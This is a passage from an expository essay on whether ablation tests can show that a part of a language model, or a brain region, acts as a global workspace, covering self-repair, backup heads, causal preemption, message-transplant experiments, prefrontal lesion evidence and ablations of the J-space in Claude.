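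Whether removing a head's output shortens the stream depends on the output's direction relative to the rest of the stream. If a stream of length 10 includes a head's output of length 1 that points the same way as the rest, removing the output leaves a length of 9, and S/S′ is 1.11. If the output is at right angles to the rest, the length falls only to 9.95 and the ratio is 1.005. If it points the opposite way, the length rises to 11 and the ratio is 0.91, so normalization adds to the loss.

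Resample ablation replaces the removed vector with another, which usually restores some of the lost length. In the right-angle case, a replacement of length 1 that is also at right angles to the rest restores the full length of 10, so normalization repairs nothing. Normalization should repair more under zero ablation, which adds nothing back.

### The disputed size of the effect

Rushing and Nanda found this for a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, which they picked because it shows the effect well. Among the 2 percent of tokens where the head's direct effect was highest, the ratio was above 1 for 91 percent under resample ablation, 99 percent under mean ablation and 100 percent under zero ablation.

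Zeroing a single last-layer head can shorten the residual stream by about 5 percent. If the logit is 12 and the head's direct effect is 0.5, zeroing the head removes 0.5, but normalization would add back about 0.6, leaving the logit about 0.1 higher than before. Rushing and Nanda saw increases like this on tokens that a zeroed head had supported. But for one head in GPT-2 Small, zeroing changed the divisor by about as much as the other two kinds of ablation did.

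Normalization offset around 30 percent of a head's direct effect, on average across heads in many layers and models. Rushing and Nanda call this figure directional, meaning that it is evidence that the effect exists but not a precise measurement. It covers only the tokens on which each head was most influential, and they limited the value for each token to between 0 and 100 percent. Because normalization often offset more than the whole direct effect, they note that the average could partly reflect this happening on 30 percent of tokens. In one place they also describe the 30 percent as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a head's direct effect is 1 and the model restores 0.6, including 0.3 from normalization, then normalization offsets 30 percent of the direct effect but accounts for half of the repair.

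Another experiment suggests that the effect is large. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, subtracted each head's output from the final stream of GPT-2 Small and normalized again with the new divisor. No later component could respond, so any gap between the change in the logit and the head's direct effect had to come from normalization. The average gap was 49 percent of the average size of the change. That average includes gaps in both directions, so not all of it is repair.

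Baroni and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work with a constant in place of the divisor. This necessarily removed the gap, and the models predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. A model that doesn't need a variable divisor is unlikely to depend on the repair that such a divisor causes. Rushing and Nanda similarly regard this repair as a side effect of the model's mathematics and the way ablation disturbs it.

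Ahmad and colleagues found almost no role for normalization in the responses they studied. A change in the divisor alone would multiply every direction's contribution by the same positive factor. That could make a direction oppose the verdict more or less strongly, but it could not make the direction support the verdict, as some of their counterweights came to do. They measured the factor on 50 pairs of statements in each of three models, then calculated how much of one prominent counterweight's response it could explain in each. It could explain at most 4.5 percent, at a dose far beyond full reversal. In half of the cases, the factor would have pushed the contribution the wrong way.

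The 4.5 percent and the 30 percent are compatible mainly because they are shares of different things. When Ahmad and colleagues fully reversed the core's signal in Llama, the ratio on true statements was 1.023, about the same as in the invented example. But they tracked a single neuron that contributed −0.04 to the verdict, and 2.3 percent of that is about 0.001. Rushing and Nanda tracked a token's whole logit, and for a logit of 12, 2.3 percent is 0.28.

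The interventions also differ. Ahmad and colleagues shifted the core's activation instead of deleting its output. If the shift adds c times the core's output vector w to the stream, the stream's squared length changes by

2c (stream · w) + c² |w|²

The first term is negative because the new signal opposes what the stream already contains. The second is positive and grows with the square of the dose, so a large enough dose lengthens the stream. On true statements in Qwen, the ratio fell to 0.89 at the strongest dose. Ahmad and colleagues accept that deletion tends to shorten the stream and say their check doesn't apply to deletion.

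These figures cover only the final normalization. Each layer also normalizes the stream before reading it, so removing one component slightly rescales the input to nearly everything after it. Any resulting change in a later component's output counts as release, backup or breakage. Gong and colleagues tested whether this rescaling could explain the backup heads in GPT-2 Small. Their method identified the known backups more accurately when they held normalization fixed, so rescaling does not explain why these heads look like backups.

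### Dividing up the repair

To find out how much each mechanism contributes, one has to measure them together in the same model. Gupta and colleagues did this on the Mary-and-John task with a simple piece of bookkeeping:

harm = deficit − release − backup − normalization

The deficit is the direct contribution the ablated heads had made to the margin, and the harm is how far the margin falls. Release is the change in the copy-suppressing heads' contributions. Backup is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and the MLP layers, and normalization is whatever remains. The terms add up by definition, so the experiment measures their sizes but doesn't test the equation.

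"Backup" here covers more than heads that take over the job of an ablated component. It includes retrieval heads that survived the ablation, and it would also include MLP layers that only erase less than before, which is a form of release.

In GPT-2 XL, ablating the ten strongest retrieval heads produced 0.97 logits of repair. Release supplied 0.32 and backup 0.51, which leaves 0.14 for normalization. In the intact model, the copy-suppressing heads had been lowering the margin by 0.41 logits, an amount Gupta and colleagues call standing suppression. Release can't add much more than this, because it comes from those heads no longer lowering the margin. With ten retrieval heads ablated, release had already reached more than three quarters of that amount. From twenty heads onward, backup supplied at least twice as much as release.

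Normalization never restored more than 0.21 logits in GPT-2 XL, and when more than about 140 heads were ablated, it slightly increased the damage. Its effect probably looks smaller here than in Rushing and Nanda's results because Gupta and colleagues measured the logit margin between two names, which was under 5 in the intact model. A ratio of 1.02 adds less than 0.1 to a margin of that size.

### Repair in larger models

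Gupta and colleagues had found much weaker repair in the largest Pythia model than in the smallest. To compare the mechanisms across sizes, they removed about 0.8 logits from each of the six models and tested them on 2,000 new prompts (rows may be off by 0.01 because of rounding):

| Pythia model | Deficit | Release | Backup | Normalization | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
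| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The three smaller models did slightly better without the heads, while the three larger ones lost more than half of the deficit. The change occurs abruptly between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. The smaller models reached the same result in different ways. Release accounted for most of the repair in the 410M model, while the 1B and 1.4B models relied almost entirely on other attention heads. A single head accounted for at least 90 percent of the positive response from attention in the 1B model, whereas it took 34 heads to reach that share in the 12B model.

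When Gupta and colleagues held that backup head at its original output, the 1B model's margin fell by only another 0.10. When they also held the copy-suppressing heads, the harm rose to 0.82, slightly more than the deficit. The copy-suppressing heads had released nothing while the backup head was free to respond, probably because the backup head kept the prediction of "Mary" strong. Once that head was held, the suppressing heads seem to have released enough to cover most of the loss. A mechanism's share of the repair therefore depends on which other mechanisms are free to act.

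Part of the decline with size occurs because the larger model had much less standing suppression to release. The suppression was about 1.1 logits in the 410M model, a quarter of the margin, but only about 0.2 logits in the 12B model, or 5 percent of the margin.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models overshoot, first favouring "Mary" too strongly and then correcting for it. This would require more suppression. When they read the margin after each layer with the logit lens, it rose above its final value in the four smaller models and then fell. In the two largest, it was highest at the output. In the four models whose earlier training stages Gupta and colleagues could examine, overshoot and suppression broadly developed together.

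This is suggestive, but nobody has manipulated either one during training. The overshoot also disappears if one compares the logit of "Mary" with the average of all other tokens instead of with "John". Weaker suppression can't explain the whole decline, because the net response of the other attention heads also shrank, from 0.75 logits in the 1.4B model to 0.09 in the 2.8B model.

Meta's OPT models show a similar trend. At a deficit of 0.5 logits, the share of the deficit left after release grew with each step up in size across four models, from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. In the largest, the suppressing heads subtracted slightly more than before. When Gupta and colleagues damaged the retrieval heads by rounding their weights to 4 bits, 41 percent of the deficit reached the output in the smallest OPT model and 98 percent in the largest. In Pythia, the share rose from 55 to 91 percent.

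The trend is less clear for untargeted damage. When a random half of the heads was switched off, repair was around zero at every size. Each size also has only one trained model, so the sudden drop after 1.4 billion parameters might be an accident of training. All the results come from a single task with sentences built from templates, and the Pythia and OPT models are several years old. The J-space was found in a far larger model, and it's unknown whether repair keeps weakening at that scale.

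### Parts that nothing replaces

A few very small parts of language models seem to have no replacement. In 2024 Mengxia Yu and colleagues discovered super weights, single entries in a model's weight matrices whose removal wrecks its predictions. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag repeated the test in five models in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026). They measured the damage with perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. In OLMo-1B, setting two weights to zero raised perplexity from 13 to 47,951 and lowered accuracy on four-choice science questions from 61 to 27 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. In Mistral-7B, removing one weight lowered accuracy from 80 to 26 percent.

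Some abilities collapsed more than others. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose from about 10 to 42,024, but its accuracy on the questions fell only from 73 to 61 percent. Choosing among four fixed answers evidently requires less of the model than producing text does.

Subramanian and colleagues conclude that some models have no such weak point, because zeroing the two largest weights in each of five other models had almost no effect. But they chose those weights by size alone, while Yu and colleagues found theirs by tracing unusually large activations back to their source. The five models may well have super weights that the search missed.

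Small sets of neurons can be just as critical. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) ranked neurons by how strongly they react to noise in the input, then set them to zero one by one until perplexity rose at least tenfold. They tested 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Reaching that threshold took three neurons in Gemma-7B, seven in Llama-3.3-70B, and 28 in a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

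The collapse can be sudden. Qin and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter model for the capital of France. With one neuron removed, it gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74, and with two removed, 0.46. With three removed, the probability fell to 0.000005, and more than 30,000 tokens ranked higher. They attribute the collapse to the loss of the whole set, but the sequence alone can't establish this, because removing only the third neuron might have had the same effect.

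The number of neurons that must be masked to cause collapse also varies between models of similar size. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports that, of two 7-billion-parameter models that process both images and text, one collapsed at the fifth step of masking and the other only at around step 1,200.

In these failures, the ablation seems to do more than remove information. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity equal to the size of its vocabulary, a few hundred thousand at most. Gemma-7B's perplexity rose to about 6 × 10²¹. To do that badly, a model has to give high probability to wrong tokens, so the ablation must have corrupted the rest of the computation.

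Massive activations, which Mingjie Sun and colleagues described in 2024, offer a possible explanation. These are entries in the residual stream, usually fewer than ten, that are orders of magnitude larger than the others. Yu and colleagues traced them to super weights. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes them as nearly constant and occurring mostly at the first token or at delimiters. A head's attention weights have to sum to 1, and these entries create an attention sink, a position where excess attention can go.

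Later layers don't seem to rebuild this arrangement. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) removed the first layer's MLP output at the first token in Llama 3 8B, and no attention sink formed at any depth. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that removing the sink completely hurts performance, though weakening it moderately can help.

*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) recounts that setting massive activations to zero does serious damage, but setting them to their average over different inputs makes almost no difference. The model therefore depends on these activations being large, but not on their varying with the text. Averaging would damage a workspace, because it would erase the contents that change with the input. Qin and colleagues argue that their critical neurons aren't simply outliers in size,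 but they removed the neurons by setting them to zero. Replacing each neuron's output with its average would show whether the model depends on what these neurons carry about the text or only on a constant.

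## Why a part can be in use though removing it costs little

A part of a network can be in use even if removing it does little harm, because another part may compensate. The argument from self-repair depends on the assumption that nothing else could compensate for losing part of a gating stage. Ablation would then be a simple test, since a part whose removal does little harm could not have been doing the gating. Lawyers use a similar "but-for" test, on which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. Philosophers have known for decades that this test fails when an effect has a spare cause, and their examples carry over to neural networks fairly directly.

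### Spare causes

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses a standard case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, so her throw fails the but-for test even though it broke the bottle. Philosophers call this preemption, and backup heads are an example in language models.

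In overdetermination, two causes act at once, and either alone would be enough. For example, lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a match. Neither passes the but-for test, because the forest would have burned without it. If the test were a complete account of causation, neither event would have caused the fire.

Halpern handles the bottle case by holding some of the actual facts fixed while changing others. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw was a cause. Taking away Billy's throw doesn't save the bottle, whichever facts we hold fixed. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) condenses this to the rule that A is a cause of B if A passes the but-for test given some appropriate further fact.

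Gong and colleagues in effect stopped Billy's rock when they removed the name movers from GPT-2 Small and held the backups at their original outputs. The margin then fell further than it had when the backups could change.

In the forest fire example, holding facts fixed doesn't help, so Halpern treats the lightning and the match together as the cause and each of them as part of it. Similarly, if a candidate wins by 17 votes to 2, no single vote made the difference, but any eight of the winner's supporters could have reversed the result by switching sides. Much the same is true of a model in which many heads support the same token.

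However, a component could be part of a cause without having done anything on the occasion in question. In another of Halpern's examples, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison someone's coffee, and a bodyguard puts an antidote in it anyway. The victim would have died only if there had been poison and no antidote, so the antidote is part of a cause of the victim's survival, even though there was no poison for it to neutralize.

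Not everyone accepts this way of defining causes. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, argues that the two main theories in Halpern's tradition violate a principle that any such theory should respect. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) still builds on the definition and uses preemption and overdetermination as its two test cases. The objection to the argument from self-repair doesn't depend on which definition is right, because it relies only on the fact that Suzy's rock broke the bottle even though removing her throw would not have saved it.

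### The same problem in neural networks

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that ablation studies of neural networks have these same problems, and classes both backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. Mueller says that in such cases, ablating single components will reveal the one that acts first but not its backup. Even this seems optimistic, because if the backup compensates fully, ablating either component leaves the output unchanged, and a search that measures only the output will miss both.

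Overdetermination could occur wherever a unit's response levels off. Suppose a unit stops responding to increases once its input reaches 4, and two neurons each add 5. Removing either neuron leaves the input at 5 and the response unchanged. But Mueller concedes that nobody had yet found simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components have the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so removing one causes a measurable loss.

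Claims of redundancy therefore need to be checked against the measured effects of removal. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) examines Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in single cells. Jointly removing two features related to the same biological pathway had 0.74 times the summed effect of removing each alone, and for three features the ratio was 0.59. The paper treats this as evidence of redundancy. But when one part can stand in for another, as the backup name movers do for the name movers, removing both does more damage than the two separate removals added together. A ratio below 1 is more typical of parts that depend on each other.

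Sometimes an ablation has no effect because the part contributed nothing. Mueller retells an example from the philosopher Ned Hall in which a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and lives. The hiker would also have lived without the boulder, and nobody would say that the boulder saved the hiker's life. Complete erasure is similar, since the two components together never affected the output. Ablation can't distinguish the boulder from Suzy's rock, because removing either one leaves the outcome unchanged.

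Mueller recommends adding activity as well as removing it. If neither child throws, adding either child's throw breaks the bottle. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) develops this idea by classifying how components combine as AND gates, OR gates or adders. Corrupting one component at a time cannot fully recover an OR gate, because the other input keeps the output on, but restoring one component at a time in a corrupted run reveals it.

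Using both interventions produced more complete circuits on three tasks, including the one about Mary and John. The circuits also varied less across 30 searches with different random seeds than when the search used corruption alone. This makes sense if the models contain OR gates, since a search using corruption alone would keep one of two interchangeable components more or less by chance.

### Transplanting a message

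Adding activity can show that a component is able to affect the output. It doesn't show what the rest of the system does with the information, which matters more for a workspace. He and Wu designed a test for this and tried it on AFGW, their small language model in which a workspace is the only route between modules.

AFGW has 6.9 million parameters and four modules, two of which have no records to read. It computes each token of an answer in four rounds. In every round, each module writes a message, and the workspace sends a weighted mixture of the messages to all the modules. He and Wu trained the model only on final answers, so it had to learn what the modules should send and how they should use what they receive.

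The test needs two inputs. In the first, the football is with Jeff in the room, and Bill is away in the hospital. In the second, Bill is in the kitchen with the football. The question is "Where is the football?" He and Wu run the model on the first input, but replace the message from the module that knows who holds what with the message it sent on the second input. The module that knows where people are still has the records from the first input. What it answers depends on how it treats the message:

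| What the receiving module does | Answer |
|---|---|
| Ignores the message | room |
| Forwards an answer that the sender had already worked out | kitchen |
| Looks up Bill in its own records | hospital |

Only the last of these combines information from both modules, which is what a workspace does according to the theory. In an ordinary transplant, the two inputs would differ only in who has the football, so Bill would be in the same place in both. Forwarding and combining would then give the same answer, so the experiment could not distinguish them.

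He and Wu first checked the test on four small networks whose design made clear which module did the computing. The test was correct in all 4,096 cases. They then applied it to four AFGW models. After the transplant, the models gave the combined answer in 1,990 of 2,048 cases (97 percent), compared with only 9 without it. They also gave the second input's answer in 20 cases after the transplant and kept the original answer in 15.

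The message works by changing what the receiving module looks up. When He and Wu left the transplanted message in place but restored the module's original memory queries, the original output returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. When they installed the altered queries without the message, they reproduced the transplant's output in 2,047 cases. When they used a message about a third person, the queries it produced led to that person's location in 572 of 586 cases.

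One message can also serve several modules at once. In a separate version of the model, one module stored who held each object, and three others stored people's locations, colors and access rights. After a single transplant, in 84 percent of cases all three gave their own combined answers, compared with 3 percent without the transplant. This is closer to broadcast in Baars's sense than a message that only one module uses.

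Ablation would have missed much of this, as two models with the same architecture show. In both, the sending module could read all the records and so could have worked out the whole answer. While training one of them, He and Wu scrambled the receiving module's records, so that only the sender had reliable information. With intact records at test time, this model answered 511 of 512 questions correctly, and the other answered all 512. Both failed on most questions when the workspace was off. But a transplant showed that the first model had learned to forward answers, since it gave the second input's answer in 511 cases, and that the other had learned to combine information, since it gave the combined answer in all 512.

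Scrambling the records on only a quarter of the relevant examples was enough to produce forwarding. When He and Wu repeated the training this way with four models, all four still mostly forwarded.

The size of an ablation loss can also overstate how much information the removed part supplied. With the workspace off, the four main models answered 21 to 27 percent of the two-step questions correctly. The best possible guesser with access only to the receiving module's records would have scored 46 to 53 percent. The models therefore lost more accuracy than the missing information accounts for, apparently because they had never learned to use the remaining information well.

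### Two systems that look alike when the workspace is removed

AFGW depends heavily on its workspace, so its results don't test the claim that a part can be in use even when removing it lowers performance only slightly. He and Wu built two other systems to test that claim.

The first kind of model, called "dual-route", has a second route between its two record-reading modules. In each round, each module also receives a signal directly from the other, bypassing the workspace. He and Wu trained two of these models and switched the workspace off on half of the training examples, so that the second route had to be able to do the job alone.

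The second system has a workspace and four modules, but a single module reads all the records and can answer two-step questions without help from the others. The final stage, which produces words, can also read the workspace directly, which it can't do in AFGW. He and Wu trained two of these "single-reader" models on short stories in which people move around and pick things up.

| | Dual-route, model 1 | Dual-route, model 2 | Single-reader, both models |
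|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 512 | 512 | 2,048 |
| Correct, intact | 364 | 363 | 2,048 |
| Correct, workspace set to zero for the modules | 342 | 357 | 2,017 |
| Answers lost | 22 | 6 | 31 |
| Outputs changed by a transplant | 76 | 134 | 0 |
| Outputs changed by noise of the same size | 3 | 2 | 0 |

For the dual-route models, the last two rows count only changes to the combined answer. The transplants show that the dual-route models were using the workspace's messages, while the single-reader models were not. Removing the workspace led to a loss of 1.2 percentage points in the second dual-route model and 1.5 in the single-reader models, so a researcher relying only on removal would conclude that the workspace did almost nothing in either system.

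In the dual-route models, each route can make up for the loss of the other. With the second route set to zero, the first model got one fewer answer right and the second model got three more. With both routes set to zero, the models got 244 and 216 fewer answers right, far more than the sum of the losses from removing each route alone. A transplant through the workspace changed only some of the outputs, probably because the second route still carried the original message. When He and Wu transplanted messages through the second route instead, 171 and 123 outputs changed to the combined answer.

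The kind of ablation also matters. Resample ablation, which replaces the workspace's messages with messages from another input, made the dual-route models lose 96 and 84 correct answers. Because the messages had been set to zero at times throughout training, the models had learned to answer without them, but messages from another input still led to wrong answers. Most language models aren't trained with whole parts switched off, so zeros may harm them more. Even so, a small drop in performance under one kind of ablation is weak evidence that a part is unused.

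The two systems differ in task and accuracy, so they are not a matched pair. The single-reader models also have no second set of records, so a transplant could show only whether they followed the new message or ignored it. Their workspace held results on their way to the output, and the models lost 405 of 2,048 answers when it was set to zero at the stage that produces words. But the modules made almost no use of what the workspace sent them.

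### In use, but not a gate

The dual-route result shows that a part can be in use even if removing it barely affects performance. But it doesn't support the claim that the workspace controls access. Once the second route exists, information can get from one module to the other without the workspace, so a message that loses the competition for the workspace could still get through.

The theory allows some information to bypass the workspace, as when people keep their posture or parse a sentence. But the second route in these models carries the information that a module needs to combine its records with another module's. If a system can combine them equally well through a private connection, the workspace is one of several channels.

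Both routes still pass through one narrow point, the receiving module's lookup in its own memory. When He and Wu transplanted a message through the second route and then restored the module's original queries, the original output returned in all but one of the 420 cases where the transplant had changed it. If anything gates the answer in these models, this lookup is a better candidate than the workspace.

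Backup of this kind also didn't arise by itself. In another pair of models, He and Wu started the second route at zero and never switched the workspace off during training. Training could have developed the second route, but the models hardly used it, and no measure of its use exceeded 5 cases in 512.

Use doesn't depend on competition either. In AFGW, learned weights determine how much of each module's message enters the mixture. He and Wu trained four more models with these weights fixed at one fifth for each of the four modules and one fifth for an empty slot. Without competition for access, the models answered 2,001 of 2,048 questions correctly, about as many as before. Transplanting a single message produced the combined answer in 1,835 cases, down from 1,990, as expected when the message makes up only a fifth of the mixture. When He and Wu transplanted the sender's messages from three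 rounds, the count rose to 2,001.

Even where the weights are learned, modules may not compete much for access. In four AFGW models with less training, the sending module received between 95.6 and 99.5 percent of the weight on average in the decisive round, and the weights barely changed between inputs with the same type of question. The type of question seems to determine which module gets access, whatever the messages contain. A transplant can therefore show that modules use what they receive, which is one of the theory's four commitments, but it provides almost no evidence about competition.

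He and Wu also tried the test in an ordinary transformer, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model first had to name the owner of an object, then find that person's locker code in a list. Transplanting the internal representation of the name raised the number of combined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. Ablating what later positions could read from the name lowered the number of correct answers only from 100 to 69, so the model had other ways to recover the name. This shows that the test can work without a built-in workspace. But He and Wu chose a task in which they knew where the message would be, and the message was a name to look up in a list, not a workspace.

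### The dispute over prefrontal damage

Neuroscientists disagree about a similar inference in people. In the neural version of global workspace theory, the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays an important role in awareness. If awareness survives the loss of this region, that looks like evidence against the theory.

In *Are the Neural Correlates of Consciousness in the Front or in the Back...?*, Boly, Massimini and colleagues (2017) collect evidence from brain damage and conclude that the prefrontal cortex is not necessary for consciousness. One patient, known as A, toured a neurological institute after surgery had removed most of both frontal lobes. Two of the four people with him were distinguished neurologists, yet for more than an hour nobody noticed anything unusual. Another patient's IQ rose after surgeons removed almost all of his prefrontal cortex on both sides to treat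 epilepsy. Damage at the back of the brain, by contrast, can take away specific contents of experience, such as colors or the ability to recognize faces.

In reply, Brian Odegaard, Robert Knight and Hakwan Lau argued in a companion article, *Should a Few Null Findings Falsify Prefrontal Theories of Conscious Perception?* (2017), that prefrontal damage does affect subjective perception and that studies finding no effect tend to use insensitive methods. Boly and colleagues mention that frontal injuries can make very brief, masked images slightly harder to see, but they take this to mean that the region adjusts perception without directly contributing to it.

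*Ischemic lesions to the inferior frontal cortex slow perceptual switching*, a newer paper, also reports a partial effect, in which people with strokes in part of the frontal lobe experience fewer changes when they look at an ambiguous image but are still aware of it. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what a prefrontal theory predicts. These findings seriously challenge a theory that the region sustains all awareness, but they could fit a theory that it helps select what a person becomes aware of.

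Brains can compensate for damage. *Functional reorganisation and recovery following cortical lesions* describes monkeys that became worse at a memory task after a lesion on one side of the frontal cortex and improved after about eight weeks. After a second lesion on the other side, they recovered only weakly. *Benefit of the doubt* cites work in which magnetic pulses briefly disrupted prefrontal cortex on one side and the other side compensated immediately, too quickly to have learned a new function. In patients who lost prefrontal tissue on both sides, compensation would have to come from the remaining prefrontal tissue or from other regions.

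Combined lesions would be a better test, as joint ablation is in a model. *A little history goes a long way* describes an experiment by Nakamura and Mishkin, who removed frontal and parietal cortex on one side of monkeys' brains and cut off visual input to the same areas on the other side. The monkeys behaved as if blind, although their visual cortex was apparently intact. This suggests that vision needs a connection to some frontal or parietal region. The experiment doesn't show that this region must be prefrontal, and the monkeys' awareness can only be inferred from their behavior.

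If the surgical reports are accurate, they strongly suggest that the prefrontal cortex isn't necessary for awareness, even if other regions compensate for its loss. But because other regions may compensate, the reports don't show that it plays no part in awareness in an undamaged brain. To support that further claim, Boly and colleagues rely on other evidence, including electrical stimulation. Stimulating the back of the brain often produces a specific experience, such as a flash of light, but stimulating most of the frontal cortex doesn't.

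Stimulation is the closest brain research comes to adding a message, but it is crude. In the dual-route models, noise as large as a real message produced hardly any combined answers, even though the workspace was in use. A pulse of current in prefrontal cortex may fail for the same reason. This defence is incomplete, because equally crude pulses do work at the back of the brain.

Recordings from undamaged brains partly support both sides. *The involvement of the human prefrontal cortex* reports prefrontal activity related to visual awareness 200 to 300 milliseconds after an image appears, even after the researchers had minimized the influence of preparing to respond. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, a study of 256 people that supporters of rival theories designed together, reports that inferior frontal cortex contained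 information about what people saw. But prefrontal cortex represented some aspects of what they saw only to a limited extent, and the ignition that the workspace theory had predicted when the image disappeared was generally absent. Recordings like these can show that information is present in a region, but not that other regions use it.

Workspace theorists can avoid the problem by making the workspace larger than prefrontal cortex. Baars, Geld and Kozma (2021), in *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex*, attribute consciousness to widespread activity linking the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. On that view, patient A lost part of a workspace and kept the rest. But as with the dual-route models, the more routes a theorist uses to explain why awareness survives, the less plausible it is that prefrontal cortex is the gate.

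*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* describes a planned experiment that should help with part of this. Researchers will interfere with prefrontal cortex in monkeys and mice and check whether they can still read the contents of the animals' perception from activity in parietal cortex. If they can't, parietal cortex must depend on prefrontal cortex for this information. If they can, prefrontal cortex might be irrelevant to these contents, or another route might have supplied them.

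## What ablation does to candidate workspaces in language models

Researchers can intervene much more precisely in a language model than in a brain. They can read out what a candidate workspace contains, delete one item and see which abilities decline. The best-studied candidate is the J-space, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Dehaene and Naccache, who discussed the work with the team during the research, describe the main ablations in their commentary.

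### The Jacobian lens

The J-space is a set of directions in the residual stream, with one direction per token at each layer. The direction for "France" is the one in which a small push most increases the model's tendency to produce "France", now or later in the text, on average over many contexts.

To find these directions, researchers measure how the final stream responds to small changes in the stream at a middle layer. They collect the responses in a matrix called a Jacobian. The number in row i and column j is the change in the i-th entry of the final stream per unit of change in the j-th entry of the middle one. The matrix differs from text to text, so they average it over many texts and positions to get J. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) gives the direction for a token as

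v = Jᵀu

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged, and u is the token's row of the unembedding matrix, adjusted for the fixed part of the final normalization. Adding a small vector δ to the middle layer then changes the token's logit by about v · δ on average.

The method averages each push's effect across contexts. Suppose one push raises the logit of "France" by 0.3 in each of two contexts, while another raises it by 1 in the first and lowers it by 1 in the second. The average effects are 0.3 and 0, so only the first push counts. Dehaene and Naccache call this averaging the central idea of the method because it separates what a model is generally ready to report from what happens to affect the output in one context.

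The Jacobian lens reads a middle layer by multiplying its residual stream by J and then applying the final normalization and the unembedding. The logit lens does the same without J.

The active contents of the J-space account for less than 10 percent of the variance in any layer. Because there is a direction for every token in the vocabulary, ablating the J-space means removing whichever directions are most active at the time. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, remove a direction d of length 1 from a stream h by replacing h with

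h − (h · d) d

An experimenter can swap one concept for another by subtracting the first concept's direction and adding the second's in the same amount. If the stream contains 3 units of "Spanish", the swap removes them and adds 3 units of "French".

### Selective losses in Claude

When Gurnee and colleagues removed all the leading J-space contents, most of Claude's basic capacities survived, but the model got worse at tasks that need flexible reasoning. It also lost coherence when they left it to talk to itself without a task.

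Swapping a single concept had more specific effects. While Claude reads a Spanish passage, its J-space contains "Spanish", even if nobody has asked about the language. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", Claude named French as the language of the passage. It also gave "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" when asked for the word for "hello", and the franc instead of the peseta when asked for the currency before the euro. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

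This fits with what enters the J-space. A model counts the characters in a line to predict where the line will end, but the count stays out of the J-space unless a task explicitly requires it. When the researchers told Claude to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, 9 and then 7 appeared in the J-space, although Claude wrote neither number.

Another experiment, inspired by Dehaene and Naccache, compared naming a concept with avoiding it. Claude read a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. It then had to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing "France" from the later workspace layers made Claude less likely to say it under both instructions, as one would expect if those layers hold the word it is about to produce. Removing it from the earlier workspace layers had almost no effect on Claude's ability to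 name France, but when Claude had to name a different country, it said "France" by mistake about five times as often.

After the early ablation, Claude could still name France, either because later layers worked out the concept again from the passage or because naming never depended on the early copy. But Claude could no longer hold the word back, and nothing compensated for that loss. Dehaene and Naccache compare holding the word back to how the prefrontal cortex helps suppress a habitual response.

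A preliminary experiment also tested whether the model could bridge a delay after its J-space was ablated. The model saw sequences in which the first word determined the last, so a sequence that began with "violin" ended with "river". Ablation impaired the prediction when many other words came in between, but not when the two words were adjacent. According to the workspace theory, people need conscious access to link two events across a gap.

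### Why selective losses are better evidence

Ablating a single head removes only one source of a concept, and a backup may write the same concept. Removing the concept's direction from the residual stream deletes it no matter which component wrote it. Repeating the removal at every layer in a band also deletes whatever later components in the band put back.

The theory also predicts that these ablations should harm reports, reasoning and deliberate control most. Researchers can test this directly by comparing performance across tasks after the same ablation, but not by measuring a fall in one token's logit.

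The comparison has a weakness, because flexible tasks may be harder, and almost any damage would then affect them first. Avoiding a word is harder than saying it, and a long gap is harder than a short one. The swaps are more convincing because general damage might stop a model from answering "peseta" but is unlikely to make it answer "franc". As in the transplant test, the wrong answer shows that later parts of the model used the new content.

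Some evidence also suggests that the effects are specific to the J-space. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long review the findings in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection Anthropic invited. They report that in multi-step reasoning tasks, changing components along J-space directions had much more effect than changing other vectors. In one such task, swapping "spider" for "ant" in the middle of the computation changed the answer from 6 legs to 8.

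### Models that run their layers several times

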